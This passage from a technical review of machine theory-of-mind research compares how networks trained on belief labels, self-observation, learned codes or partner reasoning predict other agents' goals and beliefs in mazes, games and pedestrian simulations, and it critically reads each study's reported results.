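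To choose a move, the planner repeatedly draws a possible target position from its belief, simulates a series of moves as if the target were there, and compares the average results. *Proactive Intention Recognition for Joint Human-Robot Search and Rescue Missions* (Ognibene, Mirante and Marchegiani, 2019) presents this version, designed for robots that support rescue teams. The planner adds a bonus for moves that reduce uncertainty, so it sometimes moves just to look around.

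Bianco and Ognibene ran 30 searches in each maze. A typical search took about three steps to bring the target into view and about three more to reach it. They also put three objects identical to the target in each maze as distractors, but the planner ignores them.

Unlike the beliefs that ToMnet's actors reported, the recorded belief is the one the planner uses to choose its moves.

### One network with four heads

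The network receives a map showing the walls, the four objects and the actor's last five steps. It isn't told which object is the target or how far the actor can see. A shared trunk of layers processes the map, and four heads use the result to predict

- the target's position;
- the actor's next action;
- the square where the actor will be next;
- the actor's belief about where the target is.

The design is simpler than ToMnet's, and no part of it learns an actor's character from earlier episodes.

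The first three predictions each have a single right answer. The belief head has to match a whole set of probabilities, so its error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*error = Σ b(s) log [b(s) ÷ b̂(s)]*

Here b(s) is the probability that the actor gives to square s, and b̂(s) is the network's estimate of it. The guest who has seen that the table is empty gives the table 0 and the cupboard, dishwasher and shelf 1/3 each. Suppose the network estimates 0.1 for the table and 0.3 for each other place. The table adds nothing to the sum, and each other place adds 1/3 × ln(0.333 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.035, so the error is about 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the network instead gave 0.97 to the dishwasher, where the mug really is, and 0.01 to each other place, the error would be about 1.98 nats.

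ToMnet's formula would give 1.204 for the first estimate instead of 0.105. The difference of 1.099 is the uncertainty in the guest's belief. It doesn't depend on the estimate, so training with either formula adjusts a network in the same direction.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the four errors. Bianco calculated the weights from the lowest error each head had reached, so that no head would dominate. The target head never receives the belief estimate as input, so the belief head can improve target predictions only during training, by changing what the shared trunk learns.

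### "Like them" and simulation

Winfield's and Demiris's robots simulate others, but Bianco and colleagues wanted to use an agent's knowledge of itself without simulation. They adapted the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff's "like me" theory that people understand others through representations that also apply to themselves. Their "like-them" assumption is that an agent's own beliefs and actions during a task resemble those of other agents in similar tasks.

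The network learns from the agent's records in advance, and the agent doesn't use its planner to watch someone else later. The planner can therefore keep controlling the agent's body, and the agent doesn't have to simulate a set of searches for every person it sees. Bianco and colleagues, by contrast, expect some interference between acting and learning.

A robot can also train the other three heads on other people's behaviour, because it can see how a person moves and which object she finally takes. Only the belief head depends entirely on the robot's own records.

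In the experiments, however, the "self" is largely a matter of interpretation. The network receives an overhead view of each maze, and nothing in its input or labels identifies whose beliefs it is learning. Training would have been the same if the researchers had copied the beliefs from another agent's program.

A robot that really learned from itself would also have to complete its training maps after searching, perhaps from a later tour of the room. The maps in the experiments show all four objects, but a robot doesn't know where the target is while it is searching and may never come across some of the distractors.

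### With and without the belief head

Bianco and Ognibene trained the network with and without the belief head, on 5 to 300 mazes, and tested it on 10 others. Each percentage below is how often the network identified the target, averaged over 18 networks with different starting weights. Guessing among the four objects would give 25%.

| Training mazes | With belief head | Without belief head | Difference in points | p |
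|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.26% | 61.51% | −2.3 | .043 |
| 15 | 67.54% | 66.85% | 0.7 | .077 |
| 25 | 69.45% | 67.57% | 1.9 | < .001 |
| 60 | 70.49% | 69.32% | 1.2 | < .001 |
| 120 | 71.47% | 70.46% | 1.0 | < .001 |
| 300 | 72.43% | 71.59% | 0.8 | < .001 |

The belief head made predictions worse with 5 mazes, helped most with 25, and added 0.84 points with 300. Adding more mazes also brought only small gains. The network with the belief head did about as well after 25 mazes as the network without it did after 60, and about as well after 60 as the network without it did after 120. The belief labels helped roughly as much as doubling the number of searches, which would matter to a robot that has to carry out every search itself.

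The accounts of the result with 5 mazes are inconsistent. The 2024 paper describes it as not statistically significant, but the 2022 paper gives p = .043, which is significant at the usual threshold of .05. It isn't significant at .01, the threshold both papers mention when discussing the gains. Bianco and Ognibene also made nine such comparisons, so a single p-value of .043 is weak evidence. The gains with 20 or more mazes would still be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the loss with 5 would not. The 18 networks also varied a great deal with 5 mazes, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the belief head does harm when data are very scarce.

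### Where the belief head helps most

The averages include many cases where the actor can already see the target. The actor's belief then gives the target's position, so the belief label repeats the target label. Bianco and Ognibene therefore tested more specific situations, including some with distractors on the route the actor was about to take.

| Situation | Training mazes | With belief head | Without belief head |
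|---|---|---|---|
| Target hidden from the actor, three distractors in its view | 15 | 58.17% | 51.11% |
| The same | 300 | 61.61% | 63.11% |
| Target hidden, actor has already passed one distractor | 120 | 86.22% | 79.67% |
| Target in view, one distractor on the actor's route | 120 | 56.67% | 43.83% |
| Target in view, three distractors on the actor's route | 120 | 49.33% | 43.22% |
| Target hidden, three distractors on the actor's route | 120 | 15.39% | 12.11% |

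The largest gain, nearly 13 points, came when a single distractor lay on the actor's route to a visible target. An observer that picks whatever the actor is walking towards could easily choose the distractor. When the target was hidden and three distractors lay on the route, both networks did worse than guessing, and the belief head reduced the errors only slightly. Bianco warns that results for distractors on the route varied widely between networks, perhaps because such cases were rare in training.

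Another set of tests in Bianco's thesis helps explain the gains. The target was always hidden, but the number of distractors the actor could see varied. With 25 training mazes, the belief head added 5.6 points when the actor could see three distractors, 2.9 with two, 0.9 with one, and 0 with none.

If an actor can see three objects and continues to search, it wants none of them. To predict the belief label correctly, the trunk has to compute which squares the actor has already seen without finding the target. The target head can use the same information to rule out the objects on those squares. When no object is in view, there is nothing to rule out, so the belief label doesn't help.

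The networks were still far from making this inference reliably. When the actor can see three of the four objects and is still searching, the target must be the fourth. An observer that inferred this should nearly always be right, but the best result was 63.11%, and it came from the network without the belief head.

### Why a second task can help the first

Bianco and Ognibene attribute the gains to *regularisation*, which is anything that discourages a network from memorising its training examples. A network trained on only a few mazes can fit them by learning coincidences, such as that the target was usually near a certain corner. This helps it predict those targets but not what the actor had seen, so training a shared trunk on both tasks favours features that are useful for both. With many mazes, such coincidences cancel out and the second task helps less. Bianco and Ognibene suggest that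 with very few mazes, the network memorises the belief labels too.

This would account for the rise and fall in the overall results. As further support, Bianco reports that when each network was best at estimating beliefs, it was also close to its best at identifying targets (68.81% after 25 mazes, compared with a peak of 69.45%). The two tasks therefore don't seem to compete, though this alone doesn't show that one helps the other.

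Regularisation probably explains only part of the gain. The gain depended heavily on whether the actor could see objects it didn't want, which suggests that the content of the labels also matters. Bianco and Ognibene partly accept this when they write that belief training helps the network learn to discard objects.

Neither paper reports a useful control, which would be to replace the belief head with one that predicts which squares the actor has seen. Until the target comes into view, the planner's belief contains little more than this information, since the target must be on one of the squares the actor hasn't seen. If the new head did just as well, the gain would come from learning what the actor has seen, and predicting belief would add nothing in these mazes.

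### Actors with weaker planning or another speed

Rabinowitz and colleagues worried that labels taken from an observer's own mental states might be too biased. An observer that learns only from itself may expect everyone to think as it does. Bianco and Ognibene tested this by changing the actors after training.

In one test, the actors' planner could run fewer imagined searches before each move than that of the training actors, which could run up to 250. The test actors planned worse and took up to four times as long to find the target.

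| Imagined searches | 25 mazes, with / without belief head | 120 mazes, with / without belief head |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 69.45% / 67.57% | 71.47% / 70.46% |
| 150 | 68.61% / 67.44% | 70.94% / 70.39% |
| 50 | 68.22% / 66.78% | 70.11% / 69.61% |
| 25 | 65.83% / 65.00% | 68.50% / 68.61% |

Both networks performed fairly well with the weaker planners. The belief head still gave a significant advantage with each of them after 25 training mazes. After 120 mazes, none of these differences was significant, and with 25 imagined searches the advantage had disappeared. The claim that the gain carries over to different actors therefore holds only for networks trained on a moderate amount of data.

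Bianco and colleagues also changed the actors' speed to 0.75, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.25 times the original. Accuracy stayed about the same for faster actors but fell for slower ones, which sometimes barely moved during the five steps given to the network. After brief retraining on five mazes with slower actors, the belief head's advantage became more significant.

Bianco and colleagues conclude that an observer doesn't need to be closely similar to the agents it models. But the differences they tested were mild. All the actors used the same planner, looked for the same kind of target and had the same 5-by-5 window. ToMnet had to model a wider range of actors.

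A kitchen robot would differ more from the person it observes. It never forgets where it put a mug, so its own records contain no example of forgetting. If someone who lived there went to the wrong cupboard because she had forgotten, the network would have to attribute to her a belief that the robot itself might have had. Retraining the network on her movements could improve its predictions of where she will go, but it couldn't directly correct the belief head, because nobody has labels for her beliefs.

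### How well the network estimates beliefs

All the results above concern the target. Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 one reports how accurate the belief head's estimates are, on new mazes or otherwise. The experiments show that training on belief labels can improve predictions of what an actor wants, but not that the network estimates the actor's beliefs accurately. Training the belief head could improve the trunk even if the head's estimates were poor.

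This also limits Bianco and colleagues' reply to Rabinowitz and colleagues that learning from oneself doesn't seem to introduce biases that limit the prediction of behaviour. If the network attributed too much knowledge to a weaker planner, the fault would appear first in the belief estimates and might barely change the target predictions.

The network still belongs under explicit belief learning, with ToMnet, because it has an output for the actor's belief that is trained on belief labels. Its designers supplied the planner and its rule for updating beliefs, and they limited beliefs to the target's position. The network learned to infer that belief from an actor's movements.

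Bianco and colleagues object that Baker's model requires the observer to have the actor's own POMDP, an objection that partly applies to their network too. The network doesn't receive a POMDP, but it is trained only on examples from a planner that uses the same POMDP as the actors in the tests.

Like Chen's experiment, the tests involve ignorance rather than false belief. Bianco and colleagues compare the cases with a hidden target to the false-belief test, but nobody moves the target while the actor is looking elsewhere.

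Self-observation could be extended to false beliefs without much trouble. A robot that put a mug in a cupboard and later found the cupboard empty would have records of its mistaken belief and the actions it took because of it, made while it still believed the mug was there. Those records could train the belief head on false beliefs, which the present experiments leave out.

The observer's task is also much easier than a robot's, because the observer always receives a complete map of a small maze and never has to recognise an object or a person. No humans took part as actors. Bianco had planned experiments with robots but could not run them because the pandemic restricted access to the laboratory.

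Bianco and colleagues also interpret the results as evidence about children. They treat the number of training mazes as a measure of experience and conclude that learning about beliefs could already help infants predict what others will do. The experiments show that this is possible in principle. Their comparison of the shrinking gain to a plateau or decline in theory of mind in late adulthood is strained, because the network with the belief head was most accurate after 300 mazes and only its lead over the other network had shrunk.

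### Later evidence on belief labels

No later system is known to train a model of others on its own beliefs. Cuzzolin cites earlier psychological research, rather than a new experiment, to support the principle of starting from a simulation of oneself.

Later work tests whether belief labels help when they come from another source. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict where simulated pedestrians were going. Some pedestrians wrongly believed that certain places were closed, and the simulator supplied labels for their beliefs and desires. Adding both kinds of label to a network improved its predictions in seven of eight comparisons involving new combinations of false beliefs. For example, accuracy at the end of the walk rose from 41.25% to 43.61% for pedestrians seen in training.

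This agrees with Bianco and Ognibene's finding that labels for mental states can improve predictions of goals, but the belief labels may have contributed little. When Doering and colleagues removed the belief component of a related network, its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Removing the desire component lowered accuracy substantially.

*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that labels are necessary. Its model treats beliefs as hidden variables and learns them without labels, by finding values that help predict actions. It often predicted actions as well as or better than other methods, some of which used belief labels. The tests involved single decisions and only a few possible beliefs, so in those respects they were simpler than a search through a maze.

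A robot may not need belief labels if it only has to predict which door the woman will open. But if it has to tell her what she is wrong about, its designers need to know whether its estimates of her beliefs are correct. They can't check this against the robot's own records, which show only what the robot believed.

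## Multi-agent reinforcement learning with explicit belief prediction

When several programs train together in a simulation, their designers can read every program's internal state, whereas they can't look up what a person believes. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) uses this access to make belief prediction part of the reward. Each agent has explicit beliefs, predicts what the other agents believe, and gets more reward when its predictions are right. The agents built by He and by Raileanu learned to predict only how others play or what they want.

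### Beliefs inside the policy

An ordinary deep policy turns observations into actions through layers of numbers with no stated meaning. Oguntola and colleagues inserted a layer whose outputs represent beliefs. For example, one output could stand for the belief that a door is locked. As with ToMnet's actors, training pushes these outputs towards the true state of the world, but an agent that can't see the door may still have a false belief.

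The designers choose which beliefs to include, and these rarely cover everything an agent needs in order to act. Another network therefore supplies a *residual*, a compressed summary of the observation. But if the residual also showed whether the door was locked, the policy could ignore the belief. Training prevents this by minimising the mutual information between beliefs B and residual Z, which is zero only if neither reveals anything about the other. The agent then chooses its action from both, and the full training loss is

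*loss = α × (reinforcement learning loss) + β × (error in beliefs) + γ × (information shared by B and Z)*

where α, β and γ are weights. Unlike the reports of ToMnet's actors, these beliefs feed into the choice of action, so a label taken from them records something that can influence behaviour.

### Belief prediction as a reward

Each agent also predicts the beliefs of every agent in the game. Its prediction for agent i is

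*Bᵢ = b + fᵢ(x)*

where b is its own belief and fᵢ(x) is a learned correction that depends on what it observes. With no correction, the agent assumes that everyone believes what it does.

The reward combines the score in the game with the average prediction error over all K agents:

*r = r_task + λ r_tom*, with *r_tom = −(1 ÷ K) Σ error(Bᵢ, b⁽ⁱ⁾)*

b⁽ⁱ⁾ is what agent i actually believes, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much prediction error reduces the reward. If an agent earns 2 from the task, λ is 0.5 and the average error is 0.4, its total reward is 1.8. Reducing the error to 0.1 would raise the total to 1.95.

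Oguntola and colleagues reward the agent for keeping its error in predicting others' beliefs low, which affects the situations it seeks out. The agent therefore has a reason to watch others, or to communicate, so that their beliefs stay predictable. Using the error only as an ordinary training loss would improve predictions in whatever situations came up, but wouldn't give the agent this reason.

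The network that produces an agent's own beliefs learns only from the true state of the world, and neither part of the reward changes it. If the reward did change it, an opponent could learn to produce false belief readings, or partners could settle on a constant belief that was easy to predict.

### The same sign for partners and opponents

Because λ is never negative, an agent is rewarded for correctly predicting the beliefs of both its partners and its opponents. A negative λ would reward it for misjudging an opponent's beliefs. Accurate predictions help the agent coordinate with partners and deceive opponents. The reward doesn't depend on whether the other agent's belief is true, so an agent gets full credit for recognising that its opponent is confidently wrong.

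The reward can still discourage deception in one respect. If beliefs are probabilities and the error is cross-entropy, even a perfect prediction has an error of ln 2 (about 0.69) when the opponent is evenly split between two options, but the error can fall to zero when the opponent is certain. The agent therefore has a small incentive to make its opponent certain of something, even when the task rewards keeping it in doubt.

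Rewarding an agent for changing what others believe requires care over whether to reward revealing or concealing information. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) discusses an earlier method for games with secret roles, which always rewards concealment. The method adds a reward of −log ρ, where ρ is the probability of the agent's action given its true role, divided by the probability that an observer would have given that action. If traitors take an action 60% of the time and the observer expected it with 30% probability, then ρ is 2 and the traitor's reward falls by about 0.69. The same penalty would discourage an agent from revealing its role to an ally.

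Sane and colleagues' method instead learns the value of each combination of observers' beliefs in the game, and changes the agent's policy to produce the valuable ones. The agent can then hide its role from adversaries and reveal it to allies. This method did better than the earlier one, especially in games with both adversaries and allies. It calculates the observers' beliefs with Bayes' rule rather than learning them from belief labels.

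### A test with two landmarks

Oguntola and colleagues tested their method in a simulated two-dimensional world with two landmarks, two green agents and a red adversary. One landmark is the target, but nobody is told which. The green agents earn more when one of them is near the target and the adversary is far from it. They can sense a weighted sum of their distances to the target, while the adversary has to work out the target by watching them. The game ends when the adversary reaches either landmark or time runs out. It gains from reaching the target and loses from reaching the other landmark. (The printed formula has these two the wrong way round.)

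The agents had beliefs about which landmark was the target and about the random weights in the green agents' reward. The table gives average rewards over five training runs, and higher is better for each side.

| What the agents learned | Green agents | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit beliefs | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| Own beliefs only, on both sides | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| Green agents also predicted others' beliefs | 2.76 | −17.78 |
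| Adversary also predicted others' beliefs | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side had the prediction reward did better, and its opponent did worse. Without the reward, each green agent drifted towards a different landmark and the adversary seemed to wander. Green agents with the reward sometimes swapped landmarks, and an adversary with the reward moved to a landmark more decisively.

Oguntola and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. They did not run a test in which both sides received the reward. They also did not include an agent that learned to predict others' beliefs without being rewarded for it, so the results cannot show whether the gain came from the predictions or from the behaviour the reward encouraged.

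Training requires every agent to have this kind of belief layer, and a central program must read all the beliefs to calculate the reward. During play the agents don't need access to each other's beliefs, so in principle they can play with people or with programs of a different design. The experiment doesn't test this, and an agent that learned to predict programs like itself might predict people poorly.

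The system belongs under explicit belief learning. It outputs a prediction of what each other agent believes, and its reward depends on how that prediction compares with the agent's actual belief.

### MetaMind and codes learned from oneself

*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to read other agents' beliefs. Its agent has a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next so that the agent can test plans by simulating them. The model compresses each observation into a list of numbers, which Wang and colleagues call a belief, and represents the goal with another list.

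MetaMind learns to recover both lists, the belief and the goal, from the agent's own actions. It then checks whether the agent's policy, given the recovered belief and goal, would produce the same actions. During play, it applies this to other agents' actions. This resembles Bianco and colleagues' self-observation, except that their labels gave the probability that a target was on each square. MetaMind's lists only have to help it predict rewards and future lists, so nobody can read from them where an agent thinks an enemy is.

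MetaMind also estimates another agent's belief from only that agent's latest action and inferred goal. It doesn't take into account what the agent has or hasn't seen. In the mug example, it would have no basis for estimating the woman's belief until she moved. Wang and colleagues prove that their method can identify another agent's goal if the two agents behave similarly enough, but the proof doesn't extend to beliefs.

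Wang and colleagues tested MetaMind in 13 battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where each unit sees only part of the battlefield. MetaMind had the highest win rate in nine, and MARIE, a world model that uses shared information in training, led in the other four. They then replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from another training run. After a little further training, MetaMind teams won 62.7% of battles on average, compared with 25.9% for MARIE. The codes are therefore useful for working with unfamiliar teammates, but being useful in this way isn't enough to make them beliefs.

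### A proposal that learns from actions

Tomas Leroy-Stone's *teammate-conditioned world model* divides an agent's internal state into a part for the environment and a part for the teammate. It first appeared in March, in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). The environment part has to reconstruct what the agent observes, and the teammate part has to predict the teammate's next action. For a teammate who took action a, the main term of the loss is

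*−log p(a | teammate part)*

Another term keeps the teammate part from changing abruptly between steps. When the agent plans, it can sample different values of this part to simulate different kinds of partner.

The March paper calls the teammate part an inferred mental state, but that part's training labels are actions, so the design belongs with systems that learn without beliefs. *Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026), a fuller version from May, specifies tests in Overcooked and other games but reports no experiments.

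### ToM2Vec and codes taken from a partner's reasoning

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, start from a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. During training, a copy of the same model plays the partner. A program takes ten of the partner's hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the network, from points spread across its reasoning. The main agent sees only its own side of the game and has to produce ten matching lists ẑₖ:

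*loss = 1 − (1 ÷ 10) Σ cos(ẑₖ, zₖ)*

The cosine is 1 when the predicted list ẑₖ points in the same direction as the partner's list zₖ, and 0 when they are unrelated. Training uses no belief labels and no reward from the game. During play, the agent generates the ten lists without access to the partner's reasoning, then uses them when it reasons and acts.

In Overcooked, the trained agent averaged 106.7 points, compared with 94.7 for the original model. An agent trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words reached 97.6, and one that received the partner's actual thoughts reached 117.7. Training also raised scores by an average of 17.3 points when the partner was GPT-5.4, a stronger model that had not been the partner in training.

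ToM2Vec also scored higher than the original model in a negotiation task, two card and word games and two chase games, though not every gain was statistically significant. For instance, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71% (p = 0.078).

Sivakumaran and colleagues also tested how well the agent could identify what its partner thought the agent was trying to do. They got the correct answers by asking the partner. ToM2Vec chose the correct answer from six options 52.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the original model.

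Another test closely resembles the mug example. One player puts three ingredients in cupboards and leaves, and another moves them. An observer must predict where the first player will look. ToM2Vec was right 88% of the time and the original model 74%, although both identified the ingredients' actual locations equally well. But sampling three answers from the original model and taking the majority answer also gave 88% accuracy.

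The ten lists seem to carry some information about beliefs, since the partner's reasoning presumably includes what it takes to be true. But no single list represents a belief that one can read and compare with a record, so one has to ask the agent what it attributes to its partner. ToM2Vec is therefore trained on learned codes, though unlike MetaMind's, these codes come from inside the other agent.

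### Accurate observers that fail together

A good score in a game is weak evidence that agents understand one another. Mirakhor (2026) found in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* that high scores among agents trained together can hide poor coordination, and recommended measuring directly how well agents model each other. In October 2026, Beaumaster and Schrater argued in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* that even high accuracy on such a measure doesn't show whether a team should act on the agents' predictions about each other.

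They give two reasons. One is that mistakes differ in cost. Suppose that acting on a correct inference gains 1, acting on a wrong one gains ℓ (usually a negative number), and doing nothing special gains 0. With accuracy a, the average benefit is

*B = a + (1 − a) ℓ*

If the penalty for a mistake is 1, acting is worthwhile once accuracy exceeds 50%. If the penalty is 3, accuracy has to exceed 75%. An observer that is right 70% of the time would help in the first case and do harm in the second.

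The other reason is that observers' mistakes often coincide. Suppose two robots each misjudge the woman's belief about the mug 20% of the time. If either robot can warn her, she goes without a warning only when both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time if their mistakes are independent and 20% if they always make the same ones. With the same individual accuracy, a job that requires both robots to be right fails 36% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 20% if they always make the same ones.

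Oguntola's reward has this limitation too. It averages the prediction errors, so if the error rates are unchanged, the reward is the same whether agents misread a teammate on the same occasions or on different ones.

### Three games and five language models

Beaumaster and Schrater tested the argument in a task where a coordinator assigns jobs to workers with hidden rules, in a foraging game with hidden skill levels, and in Hanabi. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. In this version, each player also had one of two secret conventions for interpreting hints, which teammates had to infer. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

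Agents needed more accurate inferences to benefit from acting on them when mistakes did more harm. In Hanabi, they needed 62% accuracy with five lives and 85% with one. When all observers made the same mistakes, the threshold with five lives rose to 73%. A team with five lives and 68% accuracy would therefore gain from acting on its inferences if the mistakes were independent, but lose if they were shared.

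In the foraging game, a coordinator that underestimates an agent's skill sends too many helpers, which wastes effort but doesn't make the attempt fail. Raising the penalty for failed attempts did not change the accuracy required for these underestimates.

Five language models then read the opening rounds of 250 Hanabi games and inferred each player's convention. The table covers players who had received a hint, since only they had given evidence of their convention. Each team has three observers.

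| Observers | Accuracy | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Equivalent number of independent observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.6% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 82.6% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

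The last column is the logarithm of the joint failure rate divided by the logarithm of the individual error rate. For Opus 5.5 this is ln 0.090 ÷ ln 0.115, or about 1.11, so two extra copies added very little. The mixed team was less accurate than the Opus team, but its members failed together less often. Letting Opus 5.5 reason for much longer used 13 times as many tokens and made it no more accurate on these players.

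A rule that approved any team above the accuracy threshold calculated for independent mistakes would have approved five language-model teams that did worse in Hanabi than a team that ignored the inferences. In the job-assignment task, where the models made many mistakes but few that badly hurt performance, the same rule would have rejected five cases in which acting on the inferences helped.

Beaumaster and Schrater registered their main predictions in advance. Of the 73 predictions for the tests they cite, 48 held, 3 held in part and 21 failed. One failed prediction was that shared mistakes would help in Hanabi with a single life, where the benefits and losses cancelled out.

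### Measuring what mistakes do to a team

Their alternative is the *Blind-Spot Gate*, which estimates the benefit of acting and approves it only if the estimate is positive:

*B̂ = b₀ + Σ qᵤcᵤ + Σ (qᵤqᵥ + Δᵤᵥ) Iᵤᵥ*

Here b₀ is the benefit when every inference is right, qᵤ is how often inference u is wrong, and cᵤ is the effect of that mistake alone. For each pair of inferences, Iᵤᵥ is the extra effect of getting both wrong, and Δᵤᵥ is how much more often this happens than it would by chance. Researchers find the effects by replaying games with correct inferences and inserting one or two mistakes. They measure the error rates separately, so the team doesn't have to act on the inferences first.

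Suppose two robots are each wrong 20% of the time. A single mistake does no harm, but two simultaneous mistakes turn a benefit of 1 into a loss of 6, so I is −7. If their mistakes are independent, the estimate is 1 − 0.04 × 7 = 0.72, and the robots should act. If they always make the same mistakes, the estimate is 1 − 0.2 × 7 = −0.4, and they should not.

Beaumaster and Schrater compared the gate with the accuracy rule on 57 combinations of language-model teams and game settings, using half of each combination's games for the estimate and half for the test. Over 20 random splits, the accuracy rule approved an average of 3.2 clearly harmful cases per split, and the gate approved none. The gate also rejected more cases in which acting would have helped, an average of 9.3 compared with 7.5 for the accuracy rule. If researchers can watch the team act in about 80 games or more, measuring the benefit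 directly works better than either method.

The gate checks only pairs of mistakes, so it can give wrong results for teams that often make many related mistakes at once. It also requires a simulator where researchers know the right answers and can insert wrong ones. The hidden facts in these experiments were work rules, skill levels and hint conventions, which stayed fixed throughout each game. But the woman's belief about the mug changes with what she sees, and nobody has yet measured how often several observers misjudge a belief like hers at the same time.

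## A network whose goal predictions depend on the beliefs it attributes

Doering and colleagues built a network that uses the beliefs and preferences it attributes to a simulated pedestrian to predict where she is going. Researchers can edit one of these beliefs and recompute the prediction, for example to predict where she would go if she thought a café was closed. ToMnet's predicted actions, by contrast, don't depend on the beliefs it reports.

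### Pedestrians who think a place is closed

The simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places, four in each of six categories: attending class, getting food, studying, socialising, exercising and resting at home. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences among the categories and among the places in each, and a list of the places she believes are open. Every place is open, so her only possible false belief is that a place is closed.

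For each walk, the simulator draws a category and then a place within it, leaving out any place she believes is closed. It then picks one of the shorter routes.

Suppose her preferences among four places to eat are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If she believes the first is closed, the simulator sets its probability to 0 and divides the others by their sum, 0.5. The probabilities become 0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If she goes out for food on 40% of her walks, visits to the second place rise from 12% to 24% of all walks. If she instead falsely believed the fourth place was closed, the probability of choosing the first would rise only from 0.5 to about 0.53, which an observer could hardly notice.

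A pedestrian who doesn't visit the first place may dislike it or think it is closed. To tell these apart, the network compares ten walks from her history with five recent ones. If she often went there and has stopped, she may believe it is closed. But five walks are weak evidence, because someone who normally visits a place on one walk in five would, by chance, skip it on all five about a third of the time.

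### Predicting through a bottleneck

The network estimates her preferences π̂ from the ten past walks, and the probability b̂ that she believes each place is open from the past and recent walks together. It then predicts

*destination = h(π̂, b̂, z)*

where z encodes the part of the current path seen so far and h is a small neural network. Doering and colleagues call this a bottleneck, because anything the network learns from earlier walks can affect the prediction only through these 48 estimates. The design follows the belief-desire-intention model, in which beliefs and desires together produce an intention. The intention here is the destination.

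The simulator supplied training labels for preferences, beliefs and destinations. The training set had 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, with eight patterns of belief. One pattern had no false beliefs, and the other seven had three to five. Two more patterns appeared only in testing.

Doering and colleagues compared the network with five other models. One of them, an inverse-planning model, combines the pedestrian's past visits with the assumption that she takes a nearly shortest route. The simulator generates routes that way, so they treat this model's accuracy as an approximate upper limit. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model's first choice of destination was right. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

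| Model | Familiar belief patterns, half the path | Familiar, whole path | New belief patterns, half the path | New, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits only | 12.3 | 12.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Bayesian model | 34.8 | 93.1 | 34.0 | 94.4 |
| Network with the current path only | 28.0 | 44.4 | 25.8 | 42.5 |
| Network with all walks, no mental-state labels | 31.5 | 45.8 | 26.3 | 41.3 |
| Network with the same labels, no bottleneck | 31.5 | 47.9 | 28.5 | 43.6 |
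| Network with the bottleneck | 36.3 | 55.6 | 34.4 | 51.9 |

Halfway along the path, the bottleneck network predicts slightly better than the Bayesian model, which was supposed to be the upper limit. A better predictor is possible because the Bayesian model has no variable for beliefs. Once the whole path is visible, the Bayesian model predicts much better than the networks, partly because they average over every step, which dilutes the evidence that the pedestrian has arrived.

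The comparison between the last two rows is uncertain. In a robustness test with more training runs, the network without the bottleneck scored 25.3% and the one with it scored 19.6%. When the simulator created many more false beliefs, the two scored about the same. Doering and colleagues therefore claim only that the network with the bottleneck remains competitive while making beliefs and preferences editable.

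### How accurate the attributed beliefs are

The network correctly classified 76.1% of the pedestrians' beliefs about whether places were open. A program that always answered "open" would have scored about 86.5%, because about 13.5% of the beliefs were "closed". Training counted errors on "closed" beliefs five times as heavily, which probably made the network label too many beliefs "closed".

A more useful measure is the F1 score for "closed" beliefs, which accounts for both false alarms and misses. Suppose a pedestrian believes that 3 of the 24 places are closed, and the network marks 7 as closed, including 2 of those 3. It gets 18 of 24 answers right, or 75%, with 2 hits, 5 false alarms and 1 miss. F1 is twice the hits divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses, which here is 4 ÷ (4 + 5 + 1) = 0.4.

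The actual F1 was 0.33 during validation and 0.39 on the test walks. Always answering "open" would score 0 and always answering "closed" would score 0.24, so the network had learned a little. It had reached 0.40 early in training, then got worse at inferring beliefs as it got better at predicting destinations.

Doering and colleagues mostly blame the shortage of "closed" examples, since F1 rose to 0.52 when they added patterns with up to 12 closed places. But the added patterns also made "closed" beliefs much more common, so always answering "closed" would score 0.46. The network's lead over this trivial answer shrank, which makes the rise in F1 weaker support for their explanation than it seems.

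### What happens when someone edits a belief

To test the bottleneck, Doering and colleagues stopped each walk halfway, edited one set of estimates and recomputed the predicted destination. When they replaced a pedestrian's preferences with equal preferences for the four places in another category, the probability of that category rose by an average of 34 percentage points. A milder edit, using the average preferences estimated for pedestrians heading to that category, raised it by 15 points.

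To test beliefs, they marked the pedestrian's real destination as closed and the other three places in its category as open. Under the simulator's rule, the destination's probability would fall to zero and the other three would share all of it. In the network, the destination's probability fell by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones, so a destination at 30% would typically still have about 28%.

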